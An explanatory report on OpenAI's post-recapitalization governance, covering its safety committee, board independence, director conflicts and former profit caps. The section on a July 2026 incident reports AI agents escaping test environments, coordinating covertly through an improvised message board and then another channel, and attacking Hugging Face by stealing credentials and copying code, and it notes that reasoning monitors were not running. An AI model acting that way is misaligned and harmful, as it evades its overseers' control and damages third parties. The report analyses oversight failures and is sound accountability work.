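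Fried and Reiter expect the phrase to apply broadly because so many AI projects raise safety questions. This is plausible, but someone has to judge whether each decision falls under it, and directors who want to consider profit have a reason to read it narrowly. The committee might correct them by taking up the matter itself, but its power to do so in a doubtful case probably depends on its unpublished contract with OpenAI Group.

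### The Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI gave the committee much of its present authority in September 2024, a year before the recapitalization. After a 90-day review, OpenAI made it an independent "Board oversight committee", Peters reported in The Verge. Kolter, a computer scientist, chaired it, and the other members were Adam D'Angelo, the retired general Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman. Company leaders were to brief the committee on safety evaluations before major releases, and it could delay a launch.

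At the time, the committee could rely on the nonprofit's authority as manager. The recapitalization ended that authority, so OpenAI promised a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.

| Feature | Before the recapitalization | Since the recapitalization |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight of safety practices | Yes, under a board resolution of 15 September 2024 | Yes |
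| Power to delay or halt a release | Yes | Yes, and OpenAI has promised both attorneys general to keep it |
| Approval right over the company's safety actions | In practice, according to the memorandum | By contract |
| Chair stays off the company's board | Not applicable, because the nonprofit's board managed the business | Yes, but may attend its meetings and receives its information |
| Notice to California before material changes to the committee's authority | No such agreement | Yes |

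The committee can halt a release even when OpenAI's risk thresholds would permit it. Those thresholds come from the Preparedness Framework, a policy for deciding whether a model's abilities are too dangerous to release without further protection. The committee might use this power if it thought the framework's tests had missed something. The memorandum describes it as a power that the committee "has and will continue to have", which implies that it existed before October 2025.

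In 2026, OpenAI had to use judgement beyond its written thresholds. The framework calls for an update before any model reaches a "critical" level of dangerous ability. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), OpenAI had not made that update when it judged that its forthcoming model Astra had critical hacking abilities. The company paused some of Astra's training and testing, announced new protections and promised to revise the framework. In early September, it planned to release Astra soon.

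The best public evidence of how the committee works is Kolter's trial testimony on 12 May 2026. He recalled "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said that on other occasions, the committee's requests for more information before its final review had also delayed a model. He said there had been no pushback.

This is evidence that the committee does more than approve whatever it receives. It is weaker evidence about the effect of the recapitalization, because one or both requests may date from the old structure. Kolter had been chair since 2024, and Not For Private Gain notes that the public lacks details of when and why the committee used its powers. The company also did not resist the requests, so the committee has yet to show publicly that it can win against executives who badly want to release a model.

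### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI had a serious safety failure with models that it was still testing. AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little human help, escaped from closed test environments and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Not For Private Gain's account, which draws on OpenAI's disclosures and press reports, gives this sequence:

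- 12 May: agents working on separate tasks begin to exchange messages on an improvised message board. An OpenAI team notices such messages that month but does not understand their significance.
- 27 June: OpenAI's staff link suspicious activity to a hacking test but advise that stopping it "was not required".
- 4 July: agents crash an internal server. OpenAI repairs it and erases the message board in the process.
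- 7 July: OpenAI resumes the tests. The agents find another way to communicate and later attack Hugging Face over a weekend.
- 16 July: Hugging Face publicly discloses the attack.
- 21 July: OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible.

About 1,200 agents had communicated, and about 700 took part in the attack. They carried out more than 17,000 actions, stole credentials and copied private code. OpenAI did not realise for a week that its own models were responsible, and later called the incident a "warning shot".

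The decisions of 27 June and 7 July were plainly about safety and security. But employees appear to have made them, and the certificate's mission-only rule applies to directors. In such a case, the rule protects the public only if directors supervise staff closely enough to learn of the problem. The committee has authority over the development of models as well as their release, so it could presumably have demanded a halt to the tests. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether anyone had told the committee about the agents' messages or the crashed server.

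On 24 July, a spokesperson said OpenAI was reviewing the incident with external advisers and "with oversight from our Safety and Security Committee", according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). OpenAI also paused AI training for two weeks. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company's new security controls would increase the computing needed for some parts of training by an average of 20%. OpenAI said the controls were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", though the incident had made the work more urgent.

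A company that cared only about money would probably have tolerated less delay and expense. But attacking another company had exposed OpenAI to lawsuits and lost customers, so even a purely commercial board might have paid for better security. In September, Not For Private Gain was still asking what the committee had done about the earlier warnings and how OpenAI had kept the committee informed.

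OpenAI and two outside research firms published reports on 26 August. In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) notes that OpenAI had still not disclosed everything. In its technical report, OpenAI (2026) concluded that the safeguards on its public products would have identified the agents' behaviour as unsafe. OpenAI had also acknowledged that its monitors for models' written reasoning did not run on these tests. It therefore had useful protections that it had not applied to its own research.

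Not For Private Gain rates OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the mission-only rule because of this and other incidents, which seems fair. The incident is strong evidence of poor safety practice but weak evidence that commercial interests had taken over, since nothing public shows that anyone continued the tests to protect profits. Staff may have misjudged the danger.

### Can a part-time committee do the job?

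The committee's members are part-time directors overseeing a company with thousands of employees. In November 2025, Not For Private Gain called it unrealistic to expect them to oversee the company alone and asked for full-time staff and expert consultants. Ten months later it had found no public evidence of dedicated oversight staff. The Foundation had made its first full-time hires in March 2026, but they were for grantmaking and general operations.

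Without its own staff, the committee depends on what company employees choose to report and how they explain it. In August 2026, OpenAI split up one group of those employees, the team that assessed catastrophic risks. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* gives a case for the change. A central team's warnings can be filed and have no effect, and specialists in biological and cyber risks may achieve more working beside the engineers. But they may also find it harder to criticise a product their own team is building. A committee with independent staff could check for this.

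OpenAI answers the criticism mostly with commitments. It says on its structure page that the committee continues its existing role over the whole organisation. The company must give the Foundation the employees, research and technology it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. OpenAI can also point to the external advisers it used after the Hugging Face attack and to Kolter's testimony that the committee got the delays it asked for.

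These are good answers to the complaint that the committee lacks access. They do less for its independence, since employees on loan from the company would be reviewing their own employer's plans. The Foundation's directors also share the blame for any shortage of resources, because they have the right to demand more, including full-time staff if the committee needs it.

### The promise to stop competing

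The Charter promises that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start assisting it. The Charter suggests "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. OpenAI made the promise because it feared that the last stage of AGI development might become a race that left no time for safety precautions.

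In 2019 this promise had the same priority over profit as the rest of the Charter. In its announcement that year, OpenAI also said it was willing to merge with a value-aligned organisation, even if investors received reduced payouts or nothing.

OpenAI Group has agreed to publish the Charter. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) says the company will use the Charter's principles to carry out the mission, and a lawyer in that office called the Charter "one of the key concessions that we got". But OpenAI Group's certificate does not include the promise, and Not For Private Gain argues that it would have to for the promise to be legally binding.

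The safety clause might have some of the same effect. Suppose a careful competitor seems likely to build AGI within two years, and assisting it could destroy much of the value of OpenAI's shares. If the decision whether to assist is a safety and security issue, OpenAI Group's directors must ignore that loss. The Charter's reason for promising such assistance supports this interpretation. If the directors regard the decision as business strategy, they must weigh the loss against the mission. The Foundation could veto a merger or a sale of major assets, but it could not order the company to help a competitor.

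OpenAI can also easily avoid the conditions by judging that a competitor is not safety-conscious enough, or that OpenAI itself is closer to AGI. In August 2026 Altman predicted that OpenAI would build something he considered AGI, at least for internal use, by the end of the year. In May 2025 OpenAI said that the capped-profit structure made sense when "there might be one dominant AGI effort", but not with many AGI companies. The promise to assist a single leading project seems to reflect the same earlier view that one effort might dominate. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that it still intends to keep the promise and to describe any preparations.

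### Did OpenAI remove safety from its mission?

OpenAI removed all references to safety from the mission statement in its tax return, as Fortune (2026) reported in February, but the nonprofit's legal purpose did not change.

In *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) compared OpenAI's tax returns for 2016 to 2024. The return for 2016 mentioned helping the world to build "safe AI technology". The word "safely" first appeared in the return for 2022, which described AI that "safely benefits humanity". The return for 2024 contains neither phrase, only a single sentence about ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. It also omits an earlier statement that OpenAI was "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". That statement had stayed in the returns for four years after OpenAI began to take investors' money. Its removal bears more directly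 on whether commercial interests control OpenAI than the removal of "safely" does.

The statement's wording matters because tax authorities can use it to judge whether a charity is keeping to its mission, but the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation sets its legal purpose. In April 2025, six months before the recapitalization, Not For Private Gain quoted that purpose as "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". The new statement in the tax return matches it. The California memorandum keeps the purpose unchanged and gives OpenAI Group the same one. Alnoor Ebrahim's article on the deletion, reprinted in Claims Journal (2026), also points to safety terms in the restructuring, including the committee's power to halt a release.

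The business's old operating agreement described the mission as ensuring that "safe artificial general intelligence is developed and benefits all of humanity". OpenAI Group's certificate leaves "safe" out of its main mission statement. The next sentence mentions efforts to "safely develop and distribute" the technology, but only as something the company "may also" support.

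## What became of the rule that directors with a financial stake could not vote on conflicts?

The published 2025 terms contain no such rule. OpenAI agreed instead that most of OpenAI Group's directors would be independent, and it left OpenAI Group's board to decide who qualifies. A director can now fail the independence test for reasons the 2019 rule did not cover, such as owning part of a supplier. But the published terms do not stop a director who fails the test from voting.

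### The 2019 rule

OpenAI set out the rule in its March 2019 announcement. Only directors without financial stakes in the partnership could vote when "the interests of limited partners and OpenAI Nonprofit's mission may conflict", which included all decisions about payouts to investors and employees. The announcement also limited such stakes to a minority of the nonprofit's directors at any one time.

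The March 2019 board had eight members, so no more than three could hold stakes. Three members were employees (Altman, Brockman and Sutskever) and five were outsiders: Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley, the philanthropy executive Holden Karnofsky, the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, and Shivon Zilis, a technology executive close to Musk. If all three employees held stakes, the board was at its limit and only the five outsiders could vote on payouts.

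OpenAI did not publish its directors' financial stakes. Altman has since said he has no direct stake. If that was already true in 2019, he could have voted on conflicts alongside the five outsiders, even though he ran the company and needed investors to keep funding it.

Brockman's stake shows how large a conflict the rule could cover. He disclosed during the trial of Musk's lawsuit that the stake was worth about $30 billion, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *OpenAI president discloses his stake in the company is worth $30B* (2026). That is about 3.5% of OpenAI's $852 billion valuation. Brockman was a director until November 2023, and until then the rule barred him from voting on payouts.

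In May 2023, Altman told the Senate that most of OpenAI's directors were independent and that independent directors "do not hold equity in OpenAI". Not For Private Gain (2025) quotes this testimony in its letter to the attorneys general. Independent directors therefore could not have a financial interest in OpenAI's profits then.

### What the rule missed

People can profit from a company without owning a stake in their own name. Altman confirmed at the trial that he has an indirect interest in OpenAI through Y Combinator, the start-up investor he once led, Bloomberg Government reported. Hoffman's charitable foundation was among OpenAI LP's first investors. He could not keep the foundation's returns, but he might still have wanted its investment to do well. If OpenAI had counted the foundation's stake as his, and all three employees held stakes, four of the eight directors would have held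 stakes, which is not a minority. The announcement did not explain how OpenAI treated indirect interests.

It also did not explain who decided whether investors' interests and the mission might conflict. Altman's dismissal in November 2023 could easily have counted as such a conflict, since investors badly wanted him to stay. If Sutskever held a stake, he would then have had to abstain, leaving the three outside directors one short of the four votes they needed, unless the bylaws counted only the directors who could vote. A rule intended to restrain investors might therefore have protected the chief executive they supported.

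The largest gap in the rule concerned directors' interests in other companies. Suppose OpenAI paid twice the market price for electricity from a company that one of its directors partly owned. The director would gain, while OpenAI's investors and its mission would both lose money. Because the investors' interests would not conflict with the mission, the voting rule would not apply, although the director would still have an ordinary legal duty of loyalty to the charity.

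The rule did not cover personal ties either. Zilis had children with Musk, who later founded a rival AI company. She told Altman and Brockman about this only in July 2022, when a news outlet was about to report it. She testified that the board considered the matter and let her stay, according to Local News Matters (2026), a Bay City News site. She also said she had not discussed her work at OpenAI with Musk.

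### Altman's investments

On 12 May 2026, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo showed the court a list of Altman's holdings in nine companies that had done business with OpenAI. Together they were worth more than $2 billion at the end of 2025, according to Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies that dealt* (2026). The list included these four:

| Company | Business | Value of Altman's stake |
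|---|---|---|
| Helion Energy | Developing nuclear fusion power | about $1.7 billion |
| Stripe | Payment software | $633 million |
| Retro Biosciences | Drugs against ageing | $258 million |
| Cerebras | AI chips | $3.2 million |

Helion is the most serious case. Altman owns about a third of the company, which has no revenue and has yet to show that fusion can produce power commercially. He first invested in 2015 and added $375 million in 2021. The stake makes up roughly 40% of the $4 billion fortune that Forbes attributes to him. Altman testified that securing energy and computing power takes up "a huge percentage" of his time at OpenAI, GeekWire reported. Until March 2026 he did that work while chairing the board of Helion, which hoped to sell energy to OpenAI.

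Altman testified that he asked OpenAI's board in late 2022 to explore working with Helion and vouched for the deal. Zilis, then a director, said the proposal was one of several incidents that made her worry about his candour. In 2024 the two companies signed an agreement that gave OpenAI an opportunity to buy power in future. Altman said he did not sign it and was "recused from it on both sides", meaning he stepped aside from the decision at each company.

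When Molo asked what recusal had meant in practice, Altman said it covered "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms". This is a real safeguard, because people without his stake could refuse the deal, but he could still suggest and recommend it. The employees who then worked on the deal would have known that their chief executive owned a third of the other company.

In a letter to Altman, the House Oversight Committee (2026) cited a Wall Street Journal report that he had later proposed a $500 million OpenAI investment in Helion. According to the report, some employees avoided an internal chat channel about the idea because they feared a court might one day read their messages.

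OpenAI's $500 million investment would have bought about 1.4% of Helion and valued the company at about $35 billion, more than six times its previous valuation. A private company's valuation usually comes from the latest price an investor paid for its shares, so one purchase can raise the value of every shareholder's stake. Altman's existing shares would have risen on paper from about $1.7 billion to more than $10 billion, a gain far larger than the $500 million Helion would have received.

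Altman was more involved in the negotiations with Reddit, which agreed in May 2024 to supply OpenAI with content. GeekWire puts the deal at $200 million. Altman's stake in Reddit was worth more than $600 million when the company went public that year, and he had sold it by the end of 2025. Molo said that Altman had an "obvious conflict" in leading the talks. Altman answered that the deal had come out of mediation under threat of legal action. The board had asked him to take part because he knew most about the matter, and it kept final approval. He called this "a well-discussed standard corporate recusal".

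OpenAI's defence has some merit. Altman could not approve the final terms of the deals he described, and OpenAI has never bought any power from Helion. A chief executive who has invested in many technology companies will also deal with some of them as suppliers. The jury did not judge these dealings, because it found that Musk had sued too late. Still, "recusal" meant quite different things in the two cases. Altman kept out of the decision on Helion's 2024 agreement, but he helped to negotiate Reddit's.

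Some of the nonprofit's directors had worried about Sam Altman's investments before they dismissed him in 2023. The House letter quotes the Journal's report that the directors knew too little about his holdings to tell how he might benefit from OpenAI's deals. After he returned, the new board set up an audit committee to review directors' and officers' conflicts of interest. OpenAI did not disclose the details, and the House committee asked for a briefing and for the company's conflict policies since 2015. Ten Republican state attorneys general also asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to examine OpenAI's documents before the company lists its shares.

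### The 2025 terms

The California Attorney General's memorandum has several provisions on conflicts of interest that could cover a stake in Helion as well as a stake in OpenAI.

- A majority of OpenAI Group's directors must be independent. They cannot be employees or managers, and they must have "no relationship or interest that could compromise their judgment". OpenAI Group's board decides whether they meet this standard.
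- Only independent directors may sit on OpenAI Group's committees for audit and risk, for compensation, and for nominations and governance.
- OpenAI must have "robust" governance guidelines and conflict of interest policies. OpenAI Group cannot change the guidelines without the Foundation's written approval.
- Directors who sit on both boards must take annual training in the duties they owe on each.

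Altman cannot sit on the compensation or audit committee, which deal with the decisions in which an executive's own interests are most obvious. The compensation committee would normally handle the chief executive's pay, and an audit committee often reviews contracts with companies that a director partly owns.

In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public confirmation that the committees existed or of who sat on them. OpenAI also had not disclosed the details of its conflict policy. The group rated compliance "uncertain", which is fair because the committees may be working well in private.

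### May directors own shares and vote?

Neither the memorandum nor the Delaware Department of Justice's list of OpenAI's commitments prohibits directors from owning OpenAI Group shares, limits how many directors may own them, or bars those with a financial stake from voting on conflicts, as the old rule did. The unpublished conflict policy may require directors to abstain in some cases, and Altman's testimony suggests that OpenAI already expects this when it deals with companies he has invested in. If the policy does require it, the public does not know which interests trigger the requirement or whether OpenAI Group shares count.

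Delaware's law on public benefit corporations does not impose a similar rule. Under Section 365, owning shares does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest when the board balances profit against the public benefit, unless it would do so at an ordinary company.

These documents also do not say whether OpenAI Group pays its outside directors in shares. Many companies do, so that directors think like owners. At those companies, "independent" mainly means independent of management, and directors who own shares can usually qualify. The 2019 rule protected the mission against investors, so it treated ownership as the problem. Not For Private Gain's table comparing the old and new structures lists the commitment to a majority-independent board as preserved. The commitment has survived, but the 2025 standard might allow a director with a large block of OpenAI shares to count as independent,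 which Altman's 2023 description of independence ruled out.

Altman still had no direct stake in OpenAI in May 2026, according to Reuters. During the restructuring he had denied rumours that he would receive 7% of the company, a stake that would be worth about $60 billion at the March 2026 valuation. The memorandum would not prevent OpenAI Group from granting him shares now, although its compensation committee would presumably have to consider the grant. If OpenAI lists its shares, it will have to disclose its directors' pay and shareholdings.

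### Who counts as independent?

OpenAI describes every member of the Foundation's board except Altman as independent, but its critics disagree. The table lists the eleven directors and the business ties that Not For Private Gain identified in September 2026. The information about D'Angelo's shares in Cerebras comes from *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign group's review of the first year.

| Director | On OpenAI Group's board? | Business tie to OpenAI or its market |
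|---|---|---|
| Bret Taylor, chair | Yes | Runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models |
| Sam Altman | Yes | OpenAI's chief executive; owns stakes in Helion and other partners |
| Adam D'Angelo | Yes | Runs Quora, whose chatbot service Poe is a major OpenAI customer; owns shares in Cerebras |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | Yes | His firm, Global Infrastructure Partners, is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centres |
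| David Vélez | Yes | Runs Nubank, a bank that is an OpenAI customer |
| Robin Vince | Yes | Runs BNY, a bank that is an OpenAI customer |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Yes | None listed |
| Paul Nakasone | Yes | None listed |
| Nicole Seligman | Yes | None listed |
| Zico Kolter | No | None listed |
| Paul Christiano | No | Joined after Not For Private Gain made its list |

OpenAI Group has nine directors, so at least five must be independent. If every tie in the table disqualified a director, only Desmond-Hellmann, Nakasone and Seligman would remain. The board therefore has to accept at least two of the other five outside directors as independent. *Obsolete*'s "The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era" made a similar count when the recapitalization closed and found that four of the eight directors at the time plausibly failed the test, which would have left the board one independent director short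 of a majority.

These ties differ in strength. BNY is a large bank that buys software from many companies, so Vince has little reason to distort OpenAI's decisions for the sake of one supplier. Taylor and D'Angelo run businesses that depend more directly on OpenAI's models. If OpenAI delayed a model by six months for safety testing, Sierra and Poe might have to wait too. That gives both men a commercial reason to prefer an early release, even if they own no OpenAI shares.

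OpenAI agreed to buy up to 750 megawatts of computing power from the chipmaker Cerebras over three years. The American Bazaar put the contract at more than $10 billion, and *OpenAI Report Card* puts it at $20 billion. Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo all owned shares in Cerebras. Altman's were worth less than 0.1% of his estimated fortune, so they probably mattered little to him. It would be more important to know what D'Angelo's shares were worth, because OpenAI calls him independent, so he may be eligible for the committee that reviews such contracts.

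In court, Altman described his recusals. The campaigners who list Taylor's and D'Angelo's interests do not report whether either man recused himself when OpenAI dealt with Sierra, Quora or Cerebras. The interests alone do not show that anyone acted improperly.

Not For Private Gain calls OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the independence requirement. That is hard to establish because, under the memorandum, independence depends on what OpenAI Group's board believes about its members. If the board made that judgement honestly, an outsider who disagrees has little basis for a challenge. The group's complaint about the standard itself is stronger, because directors are judging their own colleagues and have not published their criteria or the result.

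### One group of people, two boards

Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors, all but Kolter and Christiano, also sit on OpenAI Group's board. OpenAI appointed Christiano, an AI safety researcher, on 9 September 2026, about seven weeks before its deadline for naming a second director who would serve only the Foundation. Vélez and Vince had joined both boards in July.

Christiano's appointment satisfies Delaware's version of the requirement, which requires two directors who are not on OpenAI Group's board. California's version refers to "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director" besides Kolter. If "current" means someone who was already a director in October 2025, a newcomer does not qualify. *OpenAI Report Card*, which is otherwise very critical, accepts that the appointment met the requirement. The appointment did not remove anyone from OpenAI Group's board, so the number of people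 on both boards stayed at nine.

OpenAI says it shares directors "to avoid fragmented governance". There is a reasonable case for this. Directors who attend both boards' meetings know what the company is doing, and disputes between two separate boards might delay a decision for months.

The same people must serve only the mission at the Foundation, but at OpenAI Group they must also weigh shareholders' interests, except on safety and security. Usually one decision can satisfy both duties, but sometimes the Foundation and the other shareholders want opposite things.

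OpenAI has proposed, for example, that leading AI companies each give the American government a 5% stake. At the March 2026 valuation, 5% of OpenAI Group would be worth $42.6 billion. If the company issued new shares, all the owners would share the cost, and the Foundation would bear about $9.5 billion, assuming it holds 22.3%. If the shares came from the Foundation's own holding, it would bear the whole cost, saving the other shareholders about $33 billion. OpenAI has not said which it intends. The nine directors who sit on both boards would owe duties to both the Foundation and the other shareholders, and Kolter and Christiano could not outvote them.

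The memorandum's main remedy is annual training by OpenAI Group's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers, which is supposed to ensure that directors' duties are "to the mission, not to private or other interests". That phrase describes the duties of the Foundation's directors well, but it fits those of OpenAI Group's directors only when they decide on safety and security. Directors may be reminded in training which role they are in, but they won't learn how to vote when their two duties conflict. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to report any such conflicts and to disclose whether the Foundation has its own lawyers.

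When the recapitalization closed, three of the Safety and Security Committee's four members, D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman, were also on OpenAI Group's board. Only Kolter was not. The three must ignore shareholders' interests when they review a model for the committee, but must weigh those interests when they vote on the company's other business.

Two former OpenAI employees quoted by Obsolete disagree about how much the overlap matters. Page Hedley, who helped organise Not For Private Gain's letters, thinks it badly weakens the Foundation's power to hire and fire OpenAI Group's directors. Todor Markov thinks the damage is smaller, because the Foundation's directors still have a legal duty to the mission and the attorneys general can enforce it. Markov is right about the law, but an attorney general would first have to learn that a director had favoured the company, and both boards meet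 in private.

### The two rules compared

| Test | 2019 rule | 2025 terms |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered? | Directors with a stake in the capped-profit company | Employees, managers, and directors with any tie that OpenAI Group's board thinks could compromise their judgement |
| Who decides? | A stake was enough to disqualify a director, but OpenAI did not say who identified the conflicts | OpenAI Group's board decides who is independent |
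| What may a conflicted director not do? | Vote where investors' interests and the mission might conflict | Sit on three committees; the published terms contain no ban on voting |

The 2025 terms handle Altman's conflicts better than the 2019 rule did. If his interest through Y Combinator did not count as a financial stake, the 2019 rule let him vote on everything, including payouts. He now fails the independence test because he is an employee, regardless of what he owns. The new standard can also cover ties to Helion or Sierra, or a close relationship with a competitor.

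The published 2025 terms offer less protection than the 2019 rule against directors who own part of OpenAI. Suppose five of OpenAI Group's nine directors have shares, and the board must decide whether to delay a profitable model for six months of safety tests. The 2019 rule would have barred a board majority with financial stakes and left this decision to the directors without them. Under the 2025 terms, all nine can vote, but because this is a safety decision, the five must ignore what the delay would do to their shares. The minutes can show whether a director abstained, but not whether a director who voted was thinking about money.

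When deciding on advertising or prices, the five could even consider shareholders' interests, including their own. OpenAI could close much of this gap by publishing a conflict policy that requires directors with shares to abstain when profit and the mission conflict. Such a policy, combined with the broader test of independence, would be stronger than the 2019 rule.

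## How did the profit caps work, and would they ever have mattered?

The profit caps limited the total that each investor or employee could collect. They were so high that they would have mattered only if OpenAI had become one of the most profitable companies in the world, and at least one was due to rise by 20% a year. By October 2025, when the recapitalization ended the caps, profits on that scale no longer seemed far-fetched.

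### Following $10 million

When OpenAI announced the structure in March 2019, the technology news site TechCrunch illustrated the cap with a $10 million investment in the first round. Returns were capped at 100 times the investment, so the investor could receive up to $1 billion. If OpenAI paid this investor $100 million a year, the payments would stop after ten years, and the nonprofit would receive the money from then on.

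The cap limited the total each investor could collect from OpenAI's profits, not what OpenAI could earn in a year or what the company could be worth. Investors could take their shares of a $50 billion annual profit as long as their running totals stayed below their caps. OpenAI could be worth hundreds of billions of dollars before it had paid anyone anything. An investor who sold a stake would get the money from the buyer, not from OpenAI's profits, but a sensible buyer would pay no more than they could still collect under the cap. The cap could therefore hold down the price of a stake long before any investor reached the limit.

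OpenAI negotiated the cap with each limited partner in advance. It justified the first round's cap of 100 times the investment by the risks those investors were taking, and it expected to offer lower multiples later. The multiples had to fall as the company grew for the caps to be likely to limit returns. Someone who bought in at the March 2026 valuation of $852 billion could make 100 times their money only if OpenAI became worth about $85 trillion.

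### The known caps

The best evidence about later caps is Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers's ruling of 15 January 2026 in Musk's lawsuit, FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*. It gives the caps on three of Microsoft's investments. The largest known cap belonged to Aestas, LLC, a company through which employees held their interests. Ithildin's *Sam Altman*, an unofficial digest of the case's filings, takes the size of that cap from a pretrial statement.

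| Holder | Date | Investment | Cap | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-round investors | March 2019 | Varied | Varied | 100 |
| Microsoft | July 2019 | $1 billion | $20 billion | 20 |
| Microsoft | March 2021 | $2 billion | $12 billion | 6 |
| Microsoft | January 2023 | $10 billion | $60 billion at first | 6 |
| Aestas (employees) | January 2023 | Not applicable | $150 billion | Not applicable |

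OpenAI did lower the multiples, at least for Microsoft. Microsoft's three caps total $92 billion. Internal Microsoft documents from the trial list the same amount as the company's expected gain, according to UNN's *Microsoft expects to earn $92 billion from early investments in OpenAI*, which relays a Bloomberg report. The judge's order gives no cap for another $750 million Microsoft invested in late 2024.

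Only press reports describe the order of payment. Kahn (2023), in *Who's getting the better deal in Microsoft's $10 billion tie-up*, reported from documents seen by Fortune that Microsoft would take 75% of OpenAI's profits until it had recovered its $13 billion investment, then 49% until it had made a $92 billion profit. After that, its stake would revert to the nonprofit. Fortune (2023) cited a report by the news site Semafor that other investors would take another 49% in the second stage, leaving 2% for the nonprofit. Other press coverage of the documents said some early investors would be paid before Microsoft, but only until they had recovered their original investment.

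Suppose OpenAI made $10 billion in a year and paid it all out. In the first stage, Microsoft would get $7.5 billion. In the second, Microsoft would get $4.9 billion, the other investors would share $4.9 billion, and the nonprofit would get $200 million. Once Microsoft had reached its cap, the nonprofit would take over Microsoft's share and receive $5.1 billion.

The press reports and the court order may differ on whether the $92 billion includes Microsoft's original $13 billion investment. Kahn counts the $92 billion as profit on top of that investment, so Microsoft could collect $105 billion. The order describes most of the $92 billion as amounts that Microsoft could "redeem", which may mean that they included the investment.

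### Where does the $250 billion figure come from?

Musk alleged that OpenAI had hidden from him that its profit cap was "illusory". In support, he could point out that OpenAI had to pay out the total of all the caps, "north of $250 billion", before the nonprofit got what was left.

The figure comes from a witness who spoke for OpenAI in a deposition, which is sworn testimony taken before trial. The judge cited the deposition in the order and included the figure in a summary of facts that neither side disputed.

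The order mentions the $250 billion total in its account of 2019, but the figure probably describes the position in 2023 or later. Microsoft had not yet invested anything in March 2019. Microsoft's $92 billion and the employees' $150 billion add up to $242 billion, and $210 billion of that dates from January 2023. About $80 million of first-round money, with returns capped at 100 times the investment, would account for the remaining $8 billion.

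Musk's complaint about secrecy has some basis. OpenAI announced a cap of 100 times the investment but not the total payout this allowed, which nobody could work out without knowing how much each person had invested. The judge found no evidence that Altman had told Musk the specifics of the cap. The jury never decided whether the cap was illusory.

### The 20% yearly rise

In 2023 The Economist reported that a rule change would raise the cap of 100 times by 20% a year from 2025. The court order confirms the same increase for Microsoft's $60 billion cap. It mentions no increase for Microsoft's two earlier investments or for first-round investors, so the change may have been narrower than The Economist described.

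After *n* yearly rises of 20%, a cap is 1.2ⁿ times its original size. It doubles in about 3.8 years (ln 2 ÷ ln 1.2). After ten years it is 6.19 times as large, so the investor who put in $10 million could collect $6.19 billion instead of $1 billion. The table assumes that the first rise took effect in January 2025 and that the rule covered the first round.

| Year | Number of rises | First-round cap | Microsoft's 2023 cap |
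|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 0 | 100 times | $60 billion |
| 2025 | 1 | 120 times | $72 billion |
| 2028 | 4 | 207 times | $124 billion |
| 2034 | 10 | 619 times | $372 billion |
| 2044 | 20 | 3,834 times | $2.3 trillion |

Some increase in the cap was reasonable, because money received in 2040 is worth less than money received in 2025, and investors could not decide when OpenAI would start paying them. With a fixed cap, the nonprofit could have reduced the value of their stakes by delaying payments. But 20% a year is far above normal inflation, and few investments grow that fast for long.

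At that rate, a cap can grow faster than the payments counted toward it. Suppose OpenAI earned $100 billion a year from 2030, about what Kahn says Apple was earning in 2023, and paid it all out. Microsoft would receive roughly $50 billion a year and would reach a fixed cap of $92 billion in about two years. But with the yearly rise, its combined cap would be about $211 billion in 2030 and $342 billion in 2033. From then on the cap would grow by more than $50 billion a year, and Microsoft would never reach it.

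This calculation assumes that the 20% applied to the whole $60 billion. If it applied only to the part that OpenAI had not yet paid, Microsoft would reach its cap after about six years. The order does not specify which method the contract used, and the difference could have been worth hundreds of billions of dollars to the nonprofit.

### Sharing extreme wealth

In its announcement, OpenAI said it capped profits so that most of the value it created would benefit everyone, and it called the caps "an important first step". If the caps had stayed at $250 billion, the nonprofit would have received about $750 billion of an eventual $1 trillion in payouts, or about $9.75 trillion of $10 trillion.

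The nonprofit would have received very little of the first $250 billion. If every cap had risen by 20% a year for ten years, the caps would have totalled about $1.5 trillion, and even a company that had paid out $1 trillion might have owed the nonprofit almost nothing beyond the return on the nonprofit's own small stake. The caps were a poor way to fund a charity before profits reached that level, but were better suited to preventing a small group of owners from keeping most of the wealth if AGI turned out to be extremely profitable.

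Kahn thought Microsoft would regret its deal in only two cases. A competitor might build AGI first, or OpenAI might build it first and quickly pay Microsoft the full $105 billion. In the second case, Microsoft would have made a large profit but would own no part of one of the most powerful technologies in history.

### Weakening the motive to take risks

The caps' other purpose was to give investors less reason to push for dangerous ways of making more money. Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control* argues that removing the caps undermined OpenAI's original intention to avoid "the corrupting influence of profit-maximization".

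An obvious objection is that a cap cannot influence investors who are nowhere near it. But even a distant cap can make some gambles less attractive. Take an investor who has received nothing so far and whose stake can pay at most $100 billion:

| Plan | Average payout without a cap | Average payout with the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Develop carefully, for a certain $10 billion | $10 billion | $10 billion |
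| Rush to dominate the market, with a 10% chance of $1 trillion and a 90% chance of nothing | $100 billion | $10 billion |
| Rush for a smaller prize, with a 50% chance of $50 billion and a 50% chance of nothing | $25 billion | $25 billion |

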